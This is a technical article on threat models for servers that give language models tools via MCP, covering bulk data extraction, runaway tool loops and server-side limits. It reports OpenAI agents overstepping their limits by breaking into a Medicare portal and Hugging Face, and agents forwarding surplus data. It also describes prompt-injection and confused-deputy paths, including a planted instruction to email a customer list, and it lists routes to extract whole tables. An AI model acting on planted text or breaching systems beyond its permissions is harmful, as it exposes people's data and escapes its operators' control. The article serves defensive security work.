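# Threat models for servers that give a language model tools: bulk data extraction, runaway tool calls and server-side limits

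## What a tool server is and what it can see

A tool server is a program that offers operations, called tools, to a language model and carries them out on request. A language model on its own only produces text, so the application that runs it relies on the server for tasks such as looking up an order, querying a database or sending an email. Each request, or tool call, contains the tool's name and its arguments (the values the tool needs for that job). An agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing tool calls, reading the results and deciding when to stop.

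People who run web services have long limited the requests that other programs can send. A programmer decides in advance what an ordinary program will request, but an agent's next request depends on whatever text the model has just read. This creates two dangers for the operator, the person who runs the server. The first is bulk extraction, in which a whole dataset can leave the server through requests that each look ordinary. The second is a runaway loop, in which an agent repeats calls without making progress on its task and with nothing to stop it. This can happen without anyone intending harm. The operator has to contain both dangers while knowing very little about why any given call arrived.

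Most agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 and that now belongs to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of the protocol's programming libraries in the thirty days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. Downloads are a loose measure because an automated build can fetch the same library many times a day. The published counts also differ somewhat. For July, Model Context Protocol (2026) gave close to half a billion a month, while Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gave just over 400 million.

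Counts of actual calls are scarcer but more useful to an operator. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, were at 98 times their January level in August 2026, though it gives no absolute numbers for them. It also reports that the email service Resend passed a million calls in a month. At Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, agents now make nearly a fifth of all interactive queries.

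### The agent loop and its three parties

Every MCP tool call involves three parties: a host, a client and a server. The host is the application that runs the model, such as a chat app, a code editor or a program on a company's own machines. For each server it connects to, the host creates a client, a component that exchanges messages only with that server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives the example of the code editor Visual Studio Code, which creates one client for the server of the error-tracking service Sentry and another for a server that reads files on the user's disk. Local servers usually have a single client, while remote servers answer over the web and have many. An operator with reason to worry about other people's agents is nearly always running a remote server.

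Before any work starts, the application asks each connected server for its list of tools and puts the names, descriptions and expected arguments in front of the model. The loop then runs like this:

1. The user asks for something in ordinary language.
2. The model picks a tool from the combined list of all connected servers.
3. The model writes the arguments, following the format that the server published for that tool.
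4. The application intercepts this output, finds the client for the right server, and the client sends the call.
5. The server checks the call, does the work and returns a result.
6. The application adds the result to the conversation. The model reads it along with everything before it, and either picks another tool (back to step 2) or answers the user.

The server takes part only in step 5. MCP leaves the use of the model to the application, so the application decides how many times the loop may run, and a server cannot assume that anyone has set a maximum. The application is also responsible for human supervision. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as controlled by the model and recommends that application builders always let a person refuse a call. A tool call has no standard field to record whether anyone looked at it.

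### One tool call, field by field

Suppose a shop runs a tool server over its customer records, and a user asks an assistant which customers live in Leeds. The client would send something like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer 7Qx4...
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: search_customers

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 41,
  "method": "tools/call",
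  "params": {
    "name": "search_customers",
    "arguments": { "city": "Leeds", "limit": 20 },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
        { "name": "example-app", "version": "1.0" }
    }
  }
}
```

- `Authorization` carries the access credential, the secret that proves who is calling and what they may do. From it the server works out the caller identity: the user, organisation or application to which it attributes the call.
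- `MCP-Protocol-Version`, `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` repeat values from the body, so that equipment in front of the server can sort, count and limit calls without opening the message. If a header and the body disagree, as Google's engineers explain, the server rejects the request.
- `jsonrpc` names the general message format on which MCP builds.
- `id` lets the client match the answer to the question. It has to differ only from the client's other unanswered requests, so it tells the operator nothing about which task a call serves.
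- `method` states the kind of request, here a tool call. Asking for the list of tools is another kind.
- `name` and `arguments` are the tool call proper, and the only part the model writes.
- `_meta` holds the protocol version, the optional features that the client supports (none here), and the client's own name and version.

The response has the same `id` as the request. It contains a field that marks it complete, a list of content items (usually text), often the same data in structured form, and an error flag. When a tool fails, the server should put the error inside the result so the model can read it and try again with better arguments.

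### What changed in July 2026

Until last summer, a client opened with a handshake in which it sent its protocol version and features. The server could reply with a session identifier, which the client then attached to every later request. The server could use this identifier to keep track of things it held in memory, such as a half-filled shopping cart or an open browser window. This complicated engineering for large operators, since each client had to keep returning to the machine that held its session.

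The 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed the handshake and the session. Each request is now self-contained, so any machine can answer it. The base specification also forbids servers from inferring anything from earlier requests, even those on the same connection, because a client may send calls from unrelated conversations over one connection.

Removing sessions from MCP took away one way for operators to group calls, but sessions had never grouped them reliably. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal behind the removal, reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, most desktop applications kept one session open from launch until they closed, and web applications typically opened one per page load. A limit of a hundred calls per session would therefore never have stopped ChatGPT. Alexander recommends that operators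 use the identity behind the credential instead. The proposal also includes a survey in which a language model classified a random sample of 1,000 open-source servers. In that survey, 90% of the servers did not use the session identifier, and only 2.5% kept application data under it.

The Agentic AI Foundation recounts that a team at Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, first ran its server without sessions but could no longer tell which clients were making which calls, so it added session identifiers solely for its usage statistics.

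A server that needs to remember something between calls now uses a handle, a short identifier that it hands out in one result and expects back as an argument later. In Alexander's example the model calls `create_basket` and receives `bsk_a1b2c3`; to add shoes it calls `add_item` with that identifier and the product code. The protocol has no special notion of a handle. It is an ordinary string, and the model has to copy it from one call into the next. That brings a weakness of its own: if the application shortens a long conversation and drops the handle, the basket stays on the server with nobody able to name it. (Handles also end up in chat logs, so a server with sign-in should check the caller's permission on every call that uses one.)

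Passing the environment as an argument helps the operator, because a single line in the server's log then shows the whole request. On an older style of server described by the Agentic AI Foundation, an agent first called `select_environment` and then `tail_logs(100)`, and the second call can't be understood without knowing which environment was selected. The operator can also link calls that use the same handle, although they may come from different agents, since an agent can pass a handle to others, and many calls don't use a handle at all.

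### What reaches the operator

The table sorts the information about a call by whether the server receives it.

| Information | Reaches the server? | Reliability, or nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Access credential | Yes, where the server demands one | The server can verify it, but several people or agents may share it |
| Tool name and arguments | Yes | An exact record of the request |
| Time of arrival | Yes | The server's own clock |
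| Client name and version | Usually | The client declares them and nothing verifies them |
| The user's words | No | Fragments may turn up in the arguments |
| The model's reasoning | No | The server can ask for a reason, and the model can write anything |
| Calls to other servers | No | None |
| Which calls belong to one task | No | A shared handle or an optional tracing code |

Much of what a tool server cannot see is hidden from it by design. Model Context Protocol lists design principles for MCP, one of which is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The full history stays with the application. This protects users, because a request to prepare for a meeting may set off calls to a calendar, a chat service, a mailbox and a document store, and none of those four operators needs to know what the other three returned. It also means that no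 single operator can judge the task as a whole. Two hundred customer lookups in an afternoon may come from an agent writing two hundred renewal letters or from an agent copying the customer list, and the server's log can be identical in both cases.

The client's name is also a poor guide. The Model Context Protocol schema reference warns that the name is self-reported and unverified, and that servers should not rely on it for security decisions. *MCP leaderboard*, which the product-analytics company PostHog compiles from traffic on its own server, gives an idea of what an operator can see. In early October 2026, about 84% of sign-ins used OAuth, the usual system for granting an application access without handing over a password, and the rest used a personal key, so PostHog knew the account. It knew the model behind the call only because the agent had reported it in 71% of cases and from data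 the client attached in 5%. In the other 24%, it did not know the model.

PostHog also tries to recover some of the missing purpose by adding an extra argument to every tool, where the model is meant to state why it is making the call and what the user wants. Agents fill it in 92% of the time. This is probably a very good way to find out what customers use a server for, but it is a weak safeguard. The figure measures how often agents give an answer, not whether the answer is true, and a model under the influence of a prompt injection (text in a document or tool result that it follows as though its user had written it) could supply a plausible reason.

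A client may also attach a tracing code, in a format that software engineers use to follow one job through many systems. If accurate, the code would show which calls belong together, but the client can omit or falsify it.

The server can reach a person only by answering a call with a request for more input, such as confirmation before a query deletes data. The client then repeats the original call with the reply attached. This works only with clients that support the feature, and because the reply comes through the client, the server has no proof that a person gave it.

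### Threat models and the things at risk

A threat model is a structured account of how something could go wrong. For a tool server it needs four parts:

- the asset, the thing of value that could suffer;
- the source of harm, meaning whoever or whatever causes the harmful calls;
- the path, the sequence of permitted or wrongly permitted calls that leads from the source to the damage;
- the bound, the most damage that path can do before something the server enforces brings it to a halt.

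Security writing often focuses on the source of a threat. An operator who cannot read the user's words or the model's reasoning will frequently be unable to identify that source, and must rely mainly on limits. Those limits must be based on what the server can measure: credentials, tool names, arguments, times, and the size of its own responses.

Four assets are at stake. *Data* is the most obvious, and a leak is the hardest harm to undo because nobody can recall a copy that has left. *Computing capacity* includes processor time, memory and database connections. All callers share it, so a thousand pointless queries from one agent slow down everyone else. *Money* is at stake when the operator is charged for calls, for instance through a fee to an outside data supplier or a cloud bill that grows with use. The last asset is *the systems behind the server*. A tool server is often a thin layer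 over a database, an internal service or another company's interface, which it accesses with its own credentials. Calls can overload those systems or make unwanted changes to them even while the tool server itself runs correctly.

In the shop's customer search, the asset is the customer table, the source is unknown, and the path is a long run of `search_customers` calls under a valid credential. The specification requires servers to limit the rate of tool calls but does not specify a number. Even limits that look modest, such as sixty calls a minute and twenty records per call, would let one credential extract 1,200 records a minute, or about 1.7 million a day, and few shops have that many customers.

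## Who or what is behind a harmful call

A call that would copy a shop's whole customer table can have four sources. An honest user may ask for more than the job needs. A dishonest user may want the data for a purpose the shop never agreed to. An outsider may have planted an instruction in something the agent read. Or the agent may go wrong by itself, by making a mistake or by pursuing its goal in a way its user would have forbidden.

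Suppose a sales employee at the shop uses an assistant that signs in with her account, and this tool call reaches the server:

```json
{ "name": "search_customers", "arguments": { "limit": 100000 } }
```

With no city and such a high limit, the call amounts to "return all customers". Any of these afternoons could produce it:

- *An honest user asks for too much.* She wants to know which cities have the most customers, and tells the assistant to load everything and count. If the server has no tool that returns counts, this is even a sensible request.
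- *A dishonest user.* She starts work at a competitor next month and wants to take the list with her.
- *An injected instruction.* She asks for a summary of a complaint. The complaint contains a paragraph telling AI assistants to fetch the full customer list and email it to an outside address.
- *The agent's own mistake.* She asks how many customers live in Leeds, and the model leaves out the city.

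The tool name, arguments and credential are byte-for-byte identical in all four cases. The cases differ in what happens to the records after the server returns them, which the server cannot observe. In one case the records end up as a table of counts, in another they go to a rival's sales office, and in a third they go to a stranger's inbox. In the Leeds case they stay in the conversation, though the company that runs the assistant may keep a copy of it.

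The distinction matters once somebody investigates, because each cause needs a different remedy. The honest user needs a counting tool, and the dishonest one should lose her account. The planted text has to be removed from the complaint. To prevent mistakes like the Leeds one, the operator could make the server reject searches without a city. But none of this helps identify which of the four causes is behind a call before the server answers it.

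### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the application's instructions, the user's question and the results of tool calls as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell instructions from material it should only read. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose contributors include people from Google, Anthropic and IBM, treats this as a basic limitation of language models. An attacker can type a malicious instruction directly, or put it in a web page, email or complaint form that an agent may read.

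Planted text can also sit in a database and take effect every time an agent retrieves it, so an operator's own server may be delivering it. If the shop stores complaints exactly as customers wrote them, a single complaint can affect the agent of every employee who opens it, and the resulting calls arrive under the credentials of honest staff. Filters catch some planted text. According to *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a more thorough remedy is for the host application to isolate what the model retrieves, but the operator of a remote server has no control over that application.

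An agent acting on planted text is a confused deputy, a program that someone else tricks into using its authority for their own purpose. The person who wrote the complaint isn't allowed to search the customer table, but the assistant is. There is no confused deputy when an honest user asks for too much or an agent drops a filter, because no outsider is steering the agent. A dishonest user needs a confused deputy only to reach records that her own account can't access.

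The tool server can be the deputy too. Many servers reach their database through a single powerful account, so unless the server checks what each caller may see, a caller with narrow rights gets broad ones. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a version of this in OAuth sign-in, where a server acting as a go-between fails to check whom an authorisation belongs to, and an attacker gets it to act with another user's credential. Operators can and should prevent this by checking permissions on every call. When the agent is the deputy, the call passes the same check, because the employee is allowed to search customers.

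Both weaknesses can contribute to the same incident. The coalition cites a demonstration involving Supabase, a database service, in which researchers planted instructions in a support ticket. A coding assistant that read the ticket could then expose private tables, because its tool server had direct access to the database. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a similar problem with the tool server for the code-hosting site GitHub. Users gave that server blanket access to their accounts, which let malicious or compromised tools read private repositories and publish the contents in public ones. These attacks would have exposed far less if the servers had had narrower permissions.

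### How a model differs from a person or a script

Operators have long experience of two kinds of caller, people and scripts. A model behaves like neither.

| | Person at a screen | Fixed script | Model in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A few requests a minute | Whatever pace its author chose | About as fast as the model can write calls and the tools can answer |
| Parallel calls | Few | A number its author chose | Often several at once, and one agent may start others |
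| After a refusal | Gives up or asks a colleague | Stops, or repeats the same request | May reword the request or try another tool |
| Arguments | Whatever the form on the screen allows | Follow a pattern its author wrote | New each time, and dependent on what the model has just read |

Fortune (2026) reports that stray OpenAI agents requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times this year, and in doing so wrote their queries for FBI crime data into a log that anyone could read. This pattern is unlikely to come from a person working by hand or from a program someone designed to behave this way. The log also contained one user's access key, so anybody who found it could have made calls in that user's name. An operator who knows which credential a call carries may therefore still be wrong about who sent it.

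The most important difference is probably how the caller responds to a refusal. Wilkinolls (2026), of the security company CyberCX, describes an extortion attack in which an agent diagnosed its own failures and changed its approach, where a script would have carried on with its prepared commands. A well-meaning agent also adapts when a call fails, and the readable errors that MCP asks servers to return encourage this. An agent told that the limit may not exceed 100 may well ask for 100 customers and then for the next 100, so the error that corrects its call also shows it how to get the whole table.

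Rules based on human habits can mistake a harmless agent for an attack because it sends thirty calls in two seconds, and can miss a harmful agent that takes steps no rule anticipated. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* covers another incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their abilities. It reports that a Cloud Security Alliance inquiry, drawing on nearly 700 chief information security officers, found that the agents took "paths no human would take".

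### The Medicare portal

In the clearest case of harm without a human attacker, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The agent was researching public spending on medicines in an internal OpenAI exercise, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026).

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the government tabled in parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal, which an agency called Services Australia runs. (The Prime Minister gave the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.)

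*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the government's statement that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. According to OpenAI's notification email, the model found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file, which it read back. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

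Nobody at Services Australia appears to have noticed the intrusion. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, and emailed the agency on 10 September. Staff found the email the next day, twelve weeks after the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed before a parliamentary committee that the breach might have gone undiscovered without that email. He also called the breach accidental and said others might do the same thing on purpose.

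The lack of an attacker also complicated the response. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviewed how the government had handled the incident. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concludes that incident procedures were well designed for malicious activity but not for novel incidents of this kind. Because officials were unsure how novel the incident was, they did not consider its wider implications early on. The review also found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

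The agent used a security flaw, not bulk extraction or a runaway loop, and a limit on call frequency would probably have done little to stop it. The case still shows that the fourth source of harm is real and that an operator can miss it completely.

### How the published threat lists divide the problem

Most published lists of threats to tool servers begin with an attacker, and they classify excessive consumption and data loss differently. The table includes the list of risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit whose software risk rankings are widely used.

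| List | Excessive consumption | Data loss |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI, January 2026 | A category of its own, for missing rate limits and resource controls | Mainly under data protection, with excessive permissions under access control |
| OWASP's list for language-model applications, 2025 | "Unbounded consumption" | "Sensitive information disclosure" |
| NSA, May 2026 | Under denial of service | Spread over access control, configuration errors and the filtering of outputs |
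| Shen and colleagues, March 2026 | In one category with data loss | In one category with resource abuse |

OWASP also has a 2026 list for agents, which includes several possible causes of data loss, such as hijacked goals and abused privileges. Shen and colleagues object that OWASP's list for language-model applications describes risks in a single component, and so misses harm from a chain of tool calls.

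How threats are categorized affects what an operator does. The Coalition for Secure AI lists network and transport security as controls for excessive consumption, and sandboxing, access control and guardrails for data protection. A company that follows this closely might give the two jobs to different teams, and neither would notice that a daily quota on records limits both kinds of damage. Shen and colleagues group threats by the kind of countermeasure they need. They put stolen data and resource-consuming loops together, under data-flow monitoring and quotas, which suits a tool server better. The NSA partly combines the two threats by listing length checks and rate limiting among its measures for filtering outputs.

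All these lists cover unintended harm less thoroughly. The coalition's entry on excessive consumption opens with attackers who trigger too many calls. Shen and colleagues built their catalogue by asking what an adversary could control, inject, forge or exhaust at each layer of the protocol, and kept only threats that someone had carried out in a laboratory or in practice. That method is unlikely to identify the harm caused by an honest user who asks for too much. The coalition does warn developers, in an entry on "overreliance on the LLM", that models make errors of judgment and that a weaker model may replace the one they had in mind. The NSA concedes that deliberate exhaustion of a server can be difficult to tell from valid heavy use.

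### The argument for limits that ignore intent

If an operator usually can't identify the source of a call, it seems to follow that the limits should not depend on it. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A tool server receives calls, and nothing that proves why anyone made them.
2. The same call can come from any of the four sources.
3. The damage depends on what the call does.
4. So a hard bound on the damage has to hold for every source.

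A long sequence of calls can reveal intent even when a single call does not. If calls made with one credential request customer 1, customer 2 and so on up to customer 5,000, they are probably copying the table. The NSA therefore has good reason to ask for logs that capture a traceable sequence of actions, and for alerts on anomalies such as repeated requests.

A detector can flag a sequence of calls as suspicious only after some of them have gone through, and the records they returned have already left the server. A single call for the whole table gives it no sequence to examine. Legitimate work can also look like data extraction, as when a nightly backup reads customer records in order, and an agent that repeats a call by mistake has no bad intent to detect. Detectors can therefore stop some harmful runs early, but they miss others and sometimes stop legitimate work. A hard server-side limit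 bounds the loss when they miss a harmful run.

Another objection is that a limit strict enough for the worst caller will get in the way of honest ones. This objection also exposes a flaw in the third step. Two hundred customer records do no harm in the hands of the renewals team but a good deal in the hands of a competitor, so the damage depends on who gets the data as well as on the call. The step holds for computing capacity and money, since a heavy query uses the same amount of both whoever is behind it. The step should be corrected to claim only that the call determines the maximum possible damage. The conclusion still follows, but a limit will sometimes block calls that would have done no harm.

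How often a limit blocks honest work depends on how well the operator knows that work. Suppose a shop has 50,000 customers and its staff rarely need more than 300 records in a day. A quota of 300 different customers a day for each credential allows someone to send 200 renewal letters, while copying the whole table under one credential would take more than five months. The quarterly mailing to every customer would exceed the quota, so the shop gives that job a separate credential with a larger quota and keeps that credential away from chat assistants. The server can thus set limits by identity without judging intent. The remaining burden falls mostly on honest people with a need that nobody foresaw, who have to wait for someone to approve an exception. That seems reasonable for protecting personal data, but it would be silly for a public timetable.

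The last objection to the first step is that callers could declare their purpose. PostHog already collects reasons from most of the agents that use its server. In the Leeds example, the agent would probably write that it was counting customers in Leeds, and a server could detect that the call did not specify a city. This may catch honest mistakes, but it does little against a dishonest user or an injected instruction.

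A declaration is more useful when it is made before the agent starts work and included in the credential. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that can tie a credential to particular resources or tool parameters. The employee might grant her assistant access only to renewals due in December. The server can then refuse a call for the whole customer table, whether it came from her, a planted instruction or a mistake by the model.

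## Taking a whole dataset in one request

A single-request dump is one tool call that releases all or most of a dataset to a caller the operator never meant to have it. The customer search with a limit of 100,000 is an example, regardless of who or what caused it. A call that makes the server write the customer table to a shared folder also releases the data, even if the server's response is only "done".

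A permitted export can move the same rows as a dump, but the operator has decided beforehand who may have them and for which job, as the shop did with its quarterly mailing. That decision is recorded only in the credential and the tools it gives access to. If a colleague later pastes the mailing credential into a chat assistant, the export becomes a dump even though the software hasn't changed.

Leaking a single record is a separate fault. *The Other Side of the MCP Threat Conversation*, by Zavodchik, Fogel and Atias, describes its usual form, in which a tool checks who is calling but not whether that caller may see the requested record, so a caller can guess identifiers and read other people's data. A limit on response size can't prevent this, since one record is under any limit. Permission checks on each record can, but they wouldn't stop the sales employee's dump.

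Over-exposure means a tool returns more fields than the task needs, whereas a dump returns too many rows. For example, a user asks who lives in Leeds, and the server sends birthdays, phone numbers and order histories along with the names. When a tool has both faults, their effects multiply. If a table holds 50,000 customers with 30 fields each, one call that returns everything releases 1.5 million values. The same call would release 100,000 if the tool returned only name and city.

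### Surplus fields and where they go

Tools over-expose data mostly because it is convenient for developers. Many tools with names like "search", "get" or "list" correspond to an object in a back-end system, and Zavodchik and colleagues, who research threats at the web-security company Akamai, point out that returning that object as it is is the easiest option to program. Developers also have a reason to return more data at once, because a model often does better with everything relevant in one answer than with a series of follow-up calls.

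Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, measured what agents then do with the surplus. Their definition is narrower than the everyday one and covers only data that an agent passes on to a third party:

`D_OE = (D_trans \ (D_int ∪ D_nec)) ∩ D_total`

`D_total` is everything the source tool returned, and `D_trans` is the part the agent sent on. The formula removes from `D_trans` the data the user asked to send (`D_int`) and the data the task required (`D_nec`). The rest is over-exposed. In the paper's example, a user wants an auditor to have the date and amount of a payment, and the agent also sends the card number and security code.

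The team ran five existing agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, with simulated tools and invented data. Each test covered one path from a tool that reads the user's data to one that sends data to outsiders, using five differently worded requests. Of the 2,337 tests in which the agent completed the path at least once, 759 (32%) produced over-exposure at least once. Across individual runs, the rate was 26%. In the affected runs, 80% of the fields sent were unnecessary, and some were login secrets or customers' personal details in bulk. The team used a panel of three language models to classify which fields were necessary. People who checked the method's findings on a separate set of agents confirmed 295 of 319.

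Because the researchers wrote the requests to provoke over-exposure and ran all five agents on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, these rates don't estimate everyday use. With the same model and identical tools, Claude Code over-exposed data in 12% of runs and Codex in 34%, so the software around the model matters a great deal. The operator of a tool server doesn't choose that software but does choose which fields to return, and can prevent an agent from forwarding a field by leaving it out of the response.

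Returning less data can make the model's answers worse. *Minimizing Data Exposure in Higher Education LLM Applications* reports that fetching student data through MCP tools greatly reduced the exposure of confidential information in university advising, but the overall quality score of the advice fell from about 5.0 to 3.1. Tasks that needed little data still got good answers. An operator whose tools always return the minimum is likely to get complaints from people with complicated questions. Separate tools for simple and complicated questions are probably a better compromise than a single tool that returns very little.

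### Routes to the whole table

A list tool with no default limit is the simplest way to take a whole dataset. Called with no arguments, `list_customers` returns every row its underlying query matches. Nobody notices this in testing, when the table has forty rows. In production, a mistake like leaving the city out of the Leeds search is enough to return the whole table.

A size argument lets the model decide how much data to request. The server can publish a maximum along with the argument, but the model may never see it. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, when Anthropic's API rejects the format a server has published for a tool's arguments, Claude Code offers the tool again without any parameters, and the model calls it without seeing which arguments it accepts. The documentation therefore tells server authors to check the arguments they receive.

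A tool that accepts free-form queries gives the caller a whole query language. The example tool in Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, `query_database`, takes an SQL query as its only argument, and `SELECT * FROM customers` is a valid one. The Claude Code documentation recommends connecting a server with such a tool through a read-only database user. This helps protect against unwanted changes but doesn't stop someone from copying a table, which only requires read access. Counting the returned rows isn't reliable either, because in PostgreSQL `SELECT json_agg(c) FROM customers c` packs the entire table into a single row.

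Batch and export endpoints move large amounts of data, and a company that turns its whole web interface into tools may include them without much thought. MCP now has an extension for long jobs, called tasks, in which the server accepts a job, responds immediately and delivers the result later. Anthropic gives a report export as an example. A task on a remote server keeps running after the user closes Claude Code. The server may finish the task even if the user cancels it, so a user who notices a mistaken export can't count on stopping it.

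The last route is a tool that writes its result to a file or another service, such as `export_customers` with a destination as its argument. The tool returns only a few words to the model, so a cap on response size would not stop the export, and the operator has to count the rows the server reads instead. If the model chooses the destination, an attacker who plants an instruction for the model can choose it too.

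### The context window as an accidental limit

With direct tool calls, an agent has had trouble using a very large answer, because the answer has to fit into the model's context window, which is the text the model can take into account at once, including the reply it is writing. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of one million tokens (units of text, often parts of words) for the company's current models, and tool results count towards it. If the input alone is larger than the window, the API rejects it.

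A dataset of two million records at 100 tokens each comes to 200 million tokens, or 200 full context windows. Passing the records on is harder still, because the model has to write them out again as arguments to another call. These models can generate at most 128,000 tokens per request, about 1,280 records, so copying the whole dataset would take more than 1,500 requests. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* adds that models may make more mistakes when they copy large documents between calls, which would corrupt some of the copied data.

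The context window's size limit protects small datasets badly, and nobody designed it to protect data. The shop's 50,000 customer records take up five context windows, while a clinic's 8,000 patient records fit in one with space left over.

The applications around the model used to add a tighter limit. Xpoz's *How to increase the default token limit in Claude Code* shows an error in which Claude Code rejected a 25,013-token answer because its limit was 25,000. At that setting, one answer could hold 250 of the example records, and retrieving all two million would take 8,000 calls. Xpoz, whose server returned the oversized answer, advises users to raise the limit.

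Claude Code no longer refuses such results. By default, it now saves a text result of more than 25,000 tokens or 50,000 characters to a file and gives the model the file's location. A response from a web server fails only when it exceeds 16 MiB. If a record takes about 400 bytes, 16 MiB holds some 42,000 records, so the shop's whole table would need two calls. Users no longer lose long answers, but the change also removes most of the accidental limit. The code editor Cursor also saves large results to files. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *MCP file-read tool endlessly chains temp files for large outputs* acknowledges that the built-in file reader couldn't open results over 100,000 characters, and suggests filtering inside the tool before it returns anything.

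When Claude Code used to reject an answer, the rejection came too late to protect the operator, because the rows had already left the server and reached the user's machine. The limit made it harder for the agent to spread the data, which helps against a planted instruction to email it. It did nothing against a caller without a model. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* points out that an MCP server is a web interface and accepts requests from any client that can send them.

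### Code that moves the rows

A newer way of running agents removes the context window from the path altogether. The model writes a short program, the program calls the tools, and the results stay in the program's memory. For the shop it might look like this:

```python
rows = search_customers(limit=100000)
save_csv("customers.csv", rows)
print(len(rows), "customers saved")
```

Afterwards, the model receives only the printed line, "50000 customers saved". The code and output take up a few dozen tokens of its context window, whether the table has 50,000 rows or two million.

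Varda and Pai proposed this arrangement for MCP in *Code Mode*, a post that Cloudflare published in September 2025. Their software converts the tools of all connected servers into a programming library and gives the model a single tool, which runs code. They argue that models handle code better than tool calls because they have seen far more real code, and that feeding each result through the model just to copy it into the next call wastes time and tokens. Anthropic made a similar proposal that November. In its examples, an agent works on a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows but sees only five of them, and a program moves contact details from Google Sheets into the sales system Salesforce without the model reading them.

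Anthropic presents this last property as a gain for privacy. That is fair for the model, since personal details that never enter its context can't end up in its replies. But it increases the privacy risk for the tool server's operator, because the agent can move a large dataset as easily as a small one. To follow the complaint's planted instruction to email the customer list, an agent limited to direct calls would have to write out thousands of addresses, while an agent that can run code could just attach the file.

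Running the code in a sandbox, a closed environment, restores some control. Varda and Pai's sandbox has no internet access, so the program can reach only the tool servers that the user has connected. But if one of those servers can send email, the program can still use it to send the data out. The operator of the customer database also can't tell whether the code is running in a sandbox.

Developers have the most reason to adopt the technique where a bulk extraction could take the most data. Anthropic reports that it cut billed input tokens by about 38% on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, but raised costs by about 8% on customer-service tasks with one or two calls at a time. The company recommends it for large results and for work across many items. However, code cannot call tools that Anthropic's API reaches through an MCP connector. Other products do not have this restriction.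 Cloudflare reports in *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026) that the feature is on by default in all of its portals, which are gateways that put several MCP servers behind one address.

The code can also run on the tool server. *Code Mode*, a later Cloudflare post by Carey with the same main title, describes a server that covers more than 2,500 endpoints with two tools, one to search the documentation and one to execute a program. A single execution can fetch many pages of results, so a limit on tool calls counts one call even when the back end handles hundreds of requests. But the operator receives the whole program and can count each request it makes.

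### The Drift thefts of August 2025

In the best-documented recent case of bulk copying, people with stolen credentials, not a misbehaving agent, copied the data. Drift, Salesloft's chatbot, lets visitors to a firm's website ask the firm to contact them. Many firms had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Intruders obtained the credentials that Drift used for these connections.

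*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's investigation of a campaign that ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. Investigators found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The intruders first counted a company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. They then retrieved records, for example with a query for up to 10,000 cases at a time, and searched the copies for passwords and access keys. According to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*, Larsen said that over 700 organisations were potentially affected and that a Python program had automated the theft at each one.

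Cloudflare (2025) was among the victims and published a timeline from its own logs.

| Time (UTC) | What the intruders did |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | Logged in and listed the kinds of record in the system |
| 13 August, 19:33 | Read the structure of support cases and ran a broad query on them |
| 14 August, 00:17 to 11:09 | Counted accounts, contacts and users, then looked up the interface's usage limits |
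| 16 August, 19:28 | Counted the cases |
| 17 August, 11:11:56 to 11:15:18 | Copied the text of the cases with one job on Salesforce's bulk interface |
| 17 August, 11:15:42 | Deleted the job |

The copying took three minutes and 22 seconds. Neither investigation gives the number of records copied, but Cloudflare found 104 of its own access credentials in the stolen text and replaced them. Customers had typed such secrets into their support requests. Returning fewer fields would have done little to protect these secrets, because a support tool needs the text of the request.

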